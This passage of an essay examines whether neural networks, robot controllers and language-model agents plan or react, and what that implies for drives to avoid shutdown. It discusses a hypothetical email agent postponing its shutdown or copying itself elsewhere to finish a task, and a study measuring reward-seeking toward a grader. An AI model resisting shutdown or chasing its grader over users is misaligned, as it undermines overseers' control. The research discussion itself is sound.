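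If two routes lead away from a box, their channels suppress each other on the box's square. In one level, a box could go right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for the suppression, both stayed active. The team found the same kinds of kernels and suppression in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

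The kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a model of the game, although the training was model-free. The network compares routes crudely, because its activations don't record how long a route is. It tends to choose whichever route connects to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. Brooks's laboratory had built something similar by hand in Toto, where a signal spread from landmark to landmark until it reached the robot.

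This evidence indicates that DRC plans, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggested a model-free agent might. Taufeeque and colleagues also call DRC a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning an AI that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. But all the predictions they identified are about movements on the board. No square or channel they describe represents the computer running the network or the person who might stop it. As with Shakey, the planner has nothing from which to derive a reason to avoid being switched off.

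### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers trained DRC mainly to study planning, whereas Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine built to win. It normally combines a network that suggests moves with a search program that tries them out. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it picks a move in a single pass.

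In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a black pawn must capture it. A white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight's move looks like a mistake unless the player foresees the rook's move. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't, since a weaker network would probably rely on rules of thumb.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test squares one at a time using *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version in which a different move was best, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the square of the player's move after next (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right answer by 1.88 on average, which would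 reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the most sensitive of the squares unrelated to the puzzle's first move, this later move or the alteration lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One component in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In an even narrower test, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, could reduce a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also identify the player's later move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

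Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. He also found evidence that it considers more than one line.

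A network can look ahead and still not use the result to choose its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final layer chose another. Patching and probes showed that the network was still looking ahead in these positions. In 97 percent of them, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the right move above the one the network played.

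The right moves were mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves, and the network usually replaced them with quiet ones. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken its tendency toward safe play, it found the right move in 71.7 percent of these puzzles. This is a milder version of Alexander's story about the robot whose intelligent side module could not control the laser. Finding a planner inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the planner controls what the network does. Likewise, finding that a network could predict its own shutdown wouldn't establish that this prediction controls its behavior.

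### Is a chess network a compressed universal plan?

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to move all the planning into the training data. They took positions from 10 million games between people and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-weight network to predict the estimates. The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

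The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Stockfish, with the same time limit as when it produced the data, solved 99.8 percent and had a rating of 2713 against programs.

The network is very close to one of Schoppers's universal plans, since it returns a move for any legal position, though not always the best one. Ginsberg had doubted that a reasonable number of gates could encode such a plan for chess.

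The network must have exploited patterns in chess, as Chapman had expected of reactive systems in everyday activity, because it was too small to store its training estimates as a plain list. There were about 57 estimates for every weight. Each estimate is one of 128 values, which takes 7 bits, so a list would need about 400 bits per weight, while a computer typically uses 32 or fewer. A list would also have been of little use, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

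The network also has a weakness similar to that of Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström's machine, which flips a lamp forever. In a very good position, several moves fall into the top category of winning chances. One might lead to checkmate in three moves and another in five, but the network can't distinguish them and has no memory of its earlier moves. It may start one winning sequence, switch to another and end up with a draw. The researchers reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 percent.

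"Compressed universal plan" thus fairly describes where the network's skill came from and how the player uses it, but leaves open how the network computes its scores. Ruoss and colleagues didn't check whether the network looks ahead internally. It may have learned to, since Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. A network could compress a huge table of planned moves by learning a small planner that can regenerate them.

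### Rhymes in language models

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and it writes one token at a time. It could in principle write a rhyming line without planning ahead, by choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its researchers expected to find something like this. They studied a couplet in which the first line ends in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit".

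Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found otherwise in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to translate the model's activations into features, each ideally representing one recognizable thing. Features for possible rhyming words were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and adding those for another word changed how the second line ended, but doing the same at other positions had no effect.

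*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. Choosing a rhyme early is therefore not enough, because the words before the rhyme also have to lead up to it. Some models met this condition in a simple case, where features for "accountant" caused them to write "an" instead of "a". With couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

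Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the two parts separately in open models, whose weights anyone can download. In models with 8 to 14 billion weights, strengthening the features for a different rhyme changed the last word. The models produced the new rhyme about as accurately after the original words as after the altered ones, so the rest of the line had apparently not changed to suit it. When the researchers kept the altered words but stopped strengthening the features, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time.

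In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) report more evidence of planning, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simpler method that doesn't need a transcoder. They measured both the early choice of a rhyme and its influence on the words leading up to the rhyme. The abstract reports that similar steering also changed answers to questions, such as the answer "whale".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes the clearest failure to replicate the original result. It covers seven pairings of an open model and a transcoder, and 444 combinations of a prompt and an added word. Changing the activations at the line break never redirected the rhyme. When the researchers maintained the change throughout the line, the added word appeared in 1,545 lines, but it was the first word in 1,540 of them. The intervention had made the model write the word immediately rather than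 lead up to it.

That failure doesn't refute the finding about Claude, a different model that outsiders can't examine in the same way. The typical strength of a feature also differed by up to six orders of magnitude between transcoders, so the transcoders themselves may account for some of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws a distinction central to these disputes. A probe may be able to read the coming rhyme from the activations at a position in the text, but that position is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing those activations substantially redirects the rhyme.

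There is good evidence that some language models select a word before they write it, and mixed evidence that they shape a whole line around it. Neither finding would show that the models predict how their words will affect the world, which an instrumental drive would require. The studies also cover only activations, not reasoning that models write out before they act.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

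Examining individual networks can't show whether a capable agent must plan, or must have the knowledge that planning needs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address the second question with a theorem. Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, and they ask whether an agent can become generally capable without learning a model of it. They define a world model as the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. They prove that anyone who has a sufficiently capable agent's policy can calculate these probabilities from it, however the network was designed or trained.

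The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can observe everything and every state can be reached from every other. An action taken in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as fetching a letter and then delivering it, or a choice between two sequences. The agent must succeed at such goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

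The method works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that a sticky door opens on 7 out of 10 pushes, and a researcher wants to learn this from the mail robot's policy alone, without looking inside the robot. The robot presses either a green button or a red one, then pushes the door ten times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. With k = 6, a capable robot presses green, which has a 65 percent chance of success. With k = 7, it presses red, which has a 62 percent chance. The change from green to red shows that the door opens about 7 times in 10.

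For a true probability P, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore encode an accurate model, even if it often fails. The relative error can be very large for rare events, so the agent need not know much about them.

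The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, knowing its policy doesn't usefully narrow down the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Such an agent only has to know which action is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 2 and 1 percent. Longer goals reveal more because they can include repeated attempts. The agent's choices between goals that require different numbers of successes can be used to estimate the probabilities as well as rank them.

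The result is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes to build a general agent that encodes nothing about the effects of its actions. It doesn't count against Allen, which accepted no goals from anyone and could achieve very few. It also doesn't show that general agents plan, because a policy can contain a world model in the theorem's sense and still be reactive. An enormous printed table with the right action for every combination of history and goal would satisfy the theorem. A researcher could recover the probabilities from the table, but a robot could look up an entry without anything being predicted.

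*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. The original theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which matters more for instrumental drives. If somebody switches the mail robot off for good, it can't return to the corridor, so the original theorem doesn't cover a world with a permanent off switch. A robot that meets the theorem's other conditions must encode how often the sticky door opens, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it encodes anything about being switched off.

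## 2022 to 2026: are today's robots and language-model agents reactive or planning?

Judging by published designs, most of the networks that move robots' arms are reactive, while the language models that give them instructions can plan. The designs show what many of the leading systems compute before they act and how much time they have to do it. Few people outside the companies that build these systems can examine their weights.

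### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot's motors. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) begins with a forerunner, RT-1, from December 2022. RT-1 had 35 million weights and learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes on 13 robots of one type. RT-2, the first VLA, followed in July 2023. Its developers took a much larger network, already trained on images and text from the web, and trained it to write robot actions as if they were words.

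*GR00T N1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots. The system shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels and turns it into 64 lists of numbers. A vision-language model combines these with an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink". A second network, the action module, takes the result and the robot's current joint positions and produces the next 16 commands at once. Roboticists call this group of commands an *action chunk*.

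The action module starts with random numbers in place of the commands and corrects them in four rounds. In each round, it estimates the whole change needed to get from the starting noise to a sensible command and applies a quarter of it. For example, if an elbow angle starts at 80 degrees and the network estimates a change of −40 degrees every time, the angle goes to 70, 60, 50 and then 40 degrees.

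The module refines a single chunk and never produces a second one for comparison, so it is not trying out possibilities, though it may look that way. No step in the procedure computes where the cup would be after the eighth command. The module is therefore reactive in the sense used for the mail robot, even though its output covers several future moments. That judgment applies to the published design, and the weights could still implement a planner, as DRC's did in Sokoban.

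Most VLAs also retain very little information from earlier steps. According to Kadam and Parsa, they typically use only the current images, instruction and joint positions, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because a network trained on them can learn to rely on misleading cues. The instruction stays in the input at every step, so it works much like the destination stored in Allen's third layer, providing a goal but no prediction of what will happen.

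These robots can be slow to respond even though they are reactive. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid controlled by Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind VLA that runs on the robot. The model outputs movement in 1.6-second chunks and computes each chunk only after the robot has carried out the previous one. If somebody moves a cup a tenth of a second into a chunk, the model can't take this into account for another 1.5 seconds. Allen read its sonars about once a second, so it would usually have detected a change sooner.

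Some newer designs predict what the cameras will see. Kadam and Parsa count two among the 22 main models they compare. One, VLA-JEPA, predicts a compressed description of later video frames. The other, π0.7, uses a small world model to generate an image of the next subgoal, and the robot starts moving while the model generates the following image. But a single image of a desired result is more like a goal than a comparison of ways to reach it.

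### Fast and slow networks in one robot

A large vision-language model is too slow to control a robot's fingers. The biggest version of RT-2, with 55 billion weights, ran on computers in the cloud and produced only one to three actions a second. Several companies have since split the work between a large, slow network and a small, fast one.

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, announced such a system in *Helix* in February 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It condenses the task-relevant information into one list of numbers, called a latent vector, and writes it to shared memory. A second network, with 80 million weights, reads the latest vector along with fresh camera images and issues commands 200 times a second. Figure calls this faster network "reactive".

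In January 2026 Figure added a third network to control balance. According to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*, it runs 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The table gives rates for these and similar systems, using data from the companies and from Kadam and Parsa.

| System | Slower part, updates per second | Faster part, commands per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | cloud network, answers in under 0.16 seconds | 50 |
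| Helix (2025) | 7–9 | 200 |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | 10 | 120 |
| MemER (2025) | about 1 | about 2 |
| Helix 02 (2026) | no rate given | 200, with balance control at 1,000 |

*OpenHLM* (2026) gives ten updates a second as the typical rate at which a VLA or a human operator sends whole-body commands to a humanoid's lower-level controller.

The three-layer robots of the 1990s divided their time similarly, since the controller might switch behaviors several times before the planner finished. In Helix, the fast network issues 22 to 29 commands for each update from the slow one, but an update takes only about an eighth of a second, which leaves little time for deliberation. The subsumption layers in most of Brooks's robots ran at 25 ticks a second, between the speeds of Helix's two networks.

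Gat sorted programs by whether they stored nothing, memories or predictions, whereas Helix divides the work by speed. The two divisions need not match, since a slow network can understand a sentence without planning. Figure calls the slow network's work "high-level latent planning", but doesn't describe the network as predicting the results of several actions. GR00T N1's slow network likewise interprets the scene and passes on features.

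In Helix 02's best-known demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, making 61 movements in the right order and closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. This doesn't establish whether the robot was planning or reacting. It might have predicted that the drawer would get in the way, or it might equally have learned the whole sequence, including the hip movement, from people who had done the same.

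The balance network is a clearer case. It learned partly from over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. Staying upright keeps the robot working, and training presumably reinforced it because a fallen robot can't keep copying a recorded walk. The network's only inputs are joint positions and the body's motion, and nothing in its design computes the consequences of a fall. This is a trained-in drive in a commercial robot, but a narrow one, since it doesn't include resisting a person who reaches for the power switch.

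Joint training also changes what an inspector can find. Bonasso's planner sent down named steps, such as attaching to a site. Helix's slow network sends the fast network a list of numbers whose meaning the two networks learned together during training. If the slow network ever derived a precaution, nothing in that list would identify it by name.

### When the upper level writes its plan in words

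Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a VLA with an upper-level language model called the orchestrator. The orchestrator breaks a task into steps, sends each one to the VLA as a written instruction that people can read, and checks whether it succeeded. In the report's example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes are suitable, and sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides this into movements that take a few seconds each, and may write out a phrase such as "move the gripper to the left" before it moves.

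Turning on these written thoughts considerably improved the VLA's performance on multi-step tasks. The report attributes this to splitting a hard translation, from a long instruction to motor commands, into two easier ones. That explanation doesn't involve forecasting. A VLA that writes "move the gripper to the left" specifies its next movement without predicting what any other movement would lead to.

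The orchestrator's decision to pack a rain jacket is different, because the robot cannot sense next week's rain in London and the jacket is useful only because of that later rain. Kirsh thought a creature could not take this sort of precaution by reacting to its surroundings. Packing the jacket is also instrumental behavior, derived from a goal and a forecast, although it serves the traveler's comfort rather than the robot's survival.

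A language model has words for batteries, chargers and switches, which Shakey's model of its world did not. The sentence "Charge the robot before starting, because the task takes an hour" has the same form as "pack a jacket, because it will rain". This doesn't show that the orchestrator ever reasons this way about itself.

The successors extend the same design. In July 2026 DeepMind released a VLA that controls a whole humanoid, along with an improved orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the orchestrator manages tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, following them through the robot's cameras. After a mistake, it can find the last step the robot completed correctly and resume from there, according to *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*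 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer VLA, describing it as the company's most capable. Neither announcement gives update rates comparable to Figure's or NVIDIA's.

DeepMind also tests whether an orchestrator can predict that a task is impossible, ask for human help when it is uncertain, and refuse unsafe actions. ER 2 can stop the robot when a person comes too close. Allen's reflex did something similar with a halt wire. In ER 2, the component that triggers the stop also makes plans, so its planning could in principle prevent the stop. An independent reflex beneath it, like Allen's, would not have that weakness.

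### An agent that learns when to plan

The designers of all these robots decided in advance which part would do the slow work. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, instead trained an agent to choose at each point between reacting and planning. If it reacts, a neural network picks one action. If it plans, a search program works out the next k actions, and the agent carries them all out before it chooses again. A reactive step costs one unit of time. A plan costs half a unit per step to compute and one unit per step to carry out:

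cost of a plan = 0.5k + k = 1.5k

Ten planned steps therefore take 15 units and ten reactive steps take 10, so planning is worthwhile only if reacting would waste more than 5 units.

The reactive part consisted of four networks trained to copy the planner on half of the tasks. Their actions were often poor on the other half, and disagreement or uncertainty among the networks was a sign of this. The chooser received a score for this uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, for the current decision and the three before it. It had no direct access to the board or the room, and was trained with rewards to finish as quickly as possible.

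The agent was tested on five kinds of task. Box Push is a small version of Sokoban with three boxes. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In Fetch, it moves a robot arm with seven joints around obstacles on a table. Maze is a grid with walls, and Navigation requires smooth movement around obstacles to a goal. The table compares the agent's average time per attempt with that of always reacting and that of always making plans of whichever fixed length worked best.

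| Task | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed planning | Decisions to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44.4% |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 23.8% |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77.0% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51.1% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20.0% |

The learned choice did best in all five. Its advantage was largest for the robot arm, which reacted in 77 percent of its decisions and still took less than half as long as with the best fixed planner. That percentage overstates how much of the movement was reactive, because one decision to plan covers several steps. If every plan had lasted five steps, 100 decisions would have produced 77 reactive steps and 115 planned ones.

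Most of the arm's decisions were reactive, but an agent that only reacted took more than ten times as long. A small share of planning can matter a great deal, so an agent whose choices are mostly reactive isn't necessarily harmless.

In Box Push, the chooser relied on both its uncertainty score and the three earlier observations. Without the score, the average time rose from 24.3 to 73.9, and without the observations it rose to 110.7. The chooser itself is reactive. It doesn't forecast what a plan would achieve, and Labiosa and Hanna deliberately gave it only information that can be computed without search.

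In a further experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's actions. As they improved, the agent planned less and less, until it only reacted. Schoppers's robot also reacted without planning, but its planner had finished before the robot moved, whereas here planning and acting overlapped. If the planner had found a way around an off switch, the networks would have copied that too. The finished agent would then avoid the switch without forecasting anything, and inspecting it would not reveal where the habit came from.

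The planner in these experiments had a perfect model of its world, and nothing else in that world moved while it was computing. Delays do more harm where people walk about, and a real planner's forecasts are sometimes wrong. Adding a small amount of noise to the agent's movements was enough to raise the average share of reactive decisions from about 45 to 70 percent, mainly because long plans went wrong before the agent could finish them.

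### Three levels of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a network wrapped in other software, and whether it plans can depend on whether we mean the network alone or the whole system. Suppose an office asks such an agent to email ten letters by Friday noon. The agent's inbox contains a notice that the server it runs on will be off from Thursday night until Saturday.

The lowest level is a single pass through the network, which yields one token. Its activations can hold a prediction about the future. Probes and interventions have found look-ahead in a chess network and, less consistently, the early choice of a rhyme in language models. But the fixed number of layers limits how long a chain of consequences a pass can follow. A single pass might begin the reply "I'll send them on Friday" because those words usually follow such a request.

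Written reasoning removes much of this limit. Before acting, the model writes text that its later passes can read. For example, it might write, "If I wait until Friday, the server will be off and no letters will go out. If I send them today, all ten will arrive." These sentences name two actions, predict the result of each and provide a comparison. If the agent then sends the letters today because of that comparison, it has planned in the same sense as the mail robot that planned its route around the box. This is true even if the passes that produced the words forecast nothing individually, just as Shakey planned although the individual steps of its proofs forecast nothing.

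However, an agent's written reasoning is evidence of planning only if it causes the action. Sandmann and colleagues found that a chess network could identify the right move and play another, and a language model might similarly write a sensible comparison and then take a habitual action that doesn't depend on it. A researcher can test this by editing the reasoning, for instance by changing the shutdown date, and checking whether the action changes.

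The surrounding loop is an ordinary program that sends the model's requests to its tools, returns the results and may keep notes between sessions. It can be as simple as Alfred's sequencer and make no predictions of its own. But it can save the model's prediction, such as "server off from Thursday at 10 p.m.", in a file for the model to read on Wednesday. It can also give the model access to tools that make predictions, from a weather service to a simulation. A saved prediction can outlast the pass and the conversation that produced it, but it can also go out of date, as Gat warned about all stored information. If the engineers cancel the shutdown, the note will mislead the agent.

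So all three levels can hold a prediction, each for longer than the one before, and an agent that reasons in writing can compare several. Unlike Allen, the email agent can respond to a written notice of a power cut without a dedicated sensor.

The agent may respond harmlessly by sending the letters early, a sensible precaution that doesn't interfere with the shutdown. But postponing the shutdown or moving the program to another computer would also help, according to the same forecast, and an agent that did either for the sake of the letters would be acting on a derived drive. Its choice depends on what else it values and what its tools allow, not just on its ability to plan. The argument about reactive policies offers no reassurance here, because its second premise is that the system doesn't predict and compare outcomes, which is false of an agent whose written comparisons guide what it does.

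A language-model agent need not plan at every step. It may reason at length about the order of its tasks and then type a familiar command without writing out any reasoning first. Labiosa and Hanna point out that choosing between a quick answer and written reasoning is much like the choice their own agent learned to make.

### Games without instructions

Written reasoning that looks like planning might just repeat reasoning in the training data. Unfamiliar tasks help distinguish the two, since a stored response is useful only in situations that resemble one seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation built such a test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

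When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the same setup.

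A table of stored moves can't explain these scores, because it would have no entries for rules the model has never encountered. A better version of the stored-response explanation is that the models have general habits for exploring games, such as trying each control once, noting what changes and moving toward anything that looks like an exit. Chapman's Blockhead had shown how much a compact procedure can do without forecasts. Developers also had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar games.

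Habits of exploration probably explain part of the improvement, but they are a less convincing explanation of all of it, because the agent still has to use what it learns by exploring. If it learns in the first ten moves that a blue tile reverses the controls, it needs some way to work out what this means for a route it has never taken. A language model could do this by writing "if I cross the blue tile, left will become right". The most reasonable reading is that these agents build a rough model of each game and use it to predict, while relying on habits for much of the exploration. The scores alone can't prove this. Stronger evidence would be a record of what an agent wrote before its moves, along with a test of how altering that text affects them.

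GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so changing the software around the model raised its score by about 30 points. Some of a model's apparent ability to cope with new situations therefore depends on the loop it runs in, and a finding that a model "can't plan" may hold only for one way of running it. The March result would have been poor grounds for assuming that agents would continue to merely react.

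The evidence on VLAs points the other way, toward reactive policies. Kadam and Parsa review findings that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A robot that forecast the results of its movements from an accurate model should cope with a cup in a slightly different place. A robot that had learned which movements go with which pictures might well fail, for the same reason that the mail robot kept taking the detour after somebody moved the switch. Poor vision could also explain the failures, since even a good planner fails if it misjudges where the cup is.

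### Skills that travel and traits that don't

Anthropic's experience training its Claude models suggests that an agent can plan well in an unfamiliar game without bringing the same goals and manners to every setting. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

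In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved its score on that test, but separate audits found no such improvement. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test built on fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the advice and the test were quite different. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

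These findings give some support to the view that a learned agent is a bundle of habits, each active in its own context. This view describes the agent's dispositions better than its abilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had objected that a capable AI would plan, and today's agents do. But an agent that can plan in every context can still pursue different things in different contexts, depending on which dispositions each one brings out.

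An instrumental drive such as avoiding shutdown, if training reinforced it in coding tasks, may not appear when the same model answers email, and a willingness to accept shutdown that developers taught in conversations may be missing when the model works alone with tools. The comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that training on reasons and principles generalizes further than training on examples of the test. That could help acceptance of shutdown carry over to new situations, but the result doesn't rule out bad principles generalizing in the same way.

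Both sources come from one company and concern character and misbehavior in general, not self-preservation, so they are indirect evidence about drives. They are still relevant to how much an observer can conclude from a single setting. If the email agent lets its server go down on Thursday without objection, it may have accepted the shutdown, or nothing in that conversation may have made the unsent letters matter.

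## 1981 to 2026: tests that change the consequences and watch the behavior

If the email agent lets its server go down without objection, an observer can learn more by changing the consequences and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. Animal psychologists have used this method since 1981 to answer a similar question about rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because training has linked pressing to the sight of the lever. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the food keeps coming and the rat likes it.

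### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

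Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. A later test confirmed that the control group had acquired an aversion about as strong, so a general upset can't explain the difference. If the lever test had delivered food, even a rat acting from habit would have pressed, disliked the food and learned to press less, much as the mail robot slowly learned that its detour had become the worse route. The rats therefore got no food during the test. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had never experienced together: that pressing brings this food, and that the food is now unpleasant.

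*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated version with numerical rewards. The agent earns 1 point if it presses the lever and then goes to the food tray, and after devaluation the food is worth −1. With the mail robot's discount of 0.9, a learner with stored values would end training with a value of about 0.9 for pressing. It then learns that the food is bad, but it isn't pressing the lever at the time, so the value of pressing isn't updated and the learner still presses. A planner predicts that pressing leads to the tray, the tray to the food and the food to −1, so it stops.

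An experimenter can also leave the food unchanged and cut the connection between the lever and the food. Drummond and Niv (2020) describe both changes as ways to decide between two old theories. Edward Tolman proposed that an animal learns which action leads to which outcome, so either change should reduce pressing. Edward Thorndike proposed that it learns only to make a response in a situation. Moving the mail robot's switch was the same kind of change as disconnecting the lever from the food.

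A robot can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose it stores where each corridor leads separately from the current value of going there. It can stop heading for the offices as soon as they close for the day, but if somebody swaps the corridors' destinations, it will go to the wrong place because its record is out of date. Passing the devaluation test therefore shows that a choice depends on the current value of its outcome, but not that the animal or machine worked out a chain of consequences when choosing.

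### What long training does to a rat

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that spoiling the food reduces pressing in rats after moderate training, but that rats trained for much longer continue to press for food they no longer want. The 2024 review *Predictive representations* adds that complex tasks tend to keep behavior sensitive to the outcome, and that damage to the prefrontal cortex tends to make it habitual.

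Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with two parallel controllers. One plans with a model of the task, and the other uses stored values, like a model-free learner. They proposed that the brain relies on whichever controller should be more accurate at the time. The planner makes better use of limited experience, so it should be more reliable early on. Stored values need many repetitions to become accurate, but they are simple to use and don't accumulate the errors of a long forecast, so the brain should come to rely on them after enough practice on an unchanging task.

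Long training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed it less right after free access to alcohol, although individual animals varied. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within the experiment's six sessions. So the amount of training is a poor guide to whether an animal has a habit, and there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide for a neural network.

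### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came close to repeating the rat experiment on a language model. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to find out how much each version's behavior depended on what it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Good performance alone doesn't show this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

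The researchers therefore set the two against each other. They wrote a description of a fictional world and had a language model expand it into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one world, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents from this world and another copy on documents from a world with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so neither copy could simply imitate an example. Both copies then wrote code for tasks that didn't mention the preferences. The measure is

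grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A gap near zero would mean that the two parties have equal influence or that neither has any.

Copying the network gives the researchers an advantage over psychologists. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test twice, once after filling up on the flavor it had worked for and once after filling up on another. This keeps differences between animals from affecting the comparison, but the first test might affect the second. The researchers can avoid both problems by giving each test to a separate, identical copy of the network.

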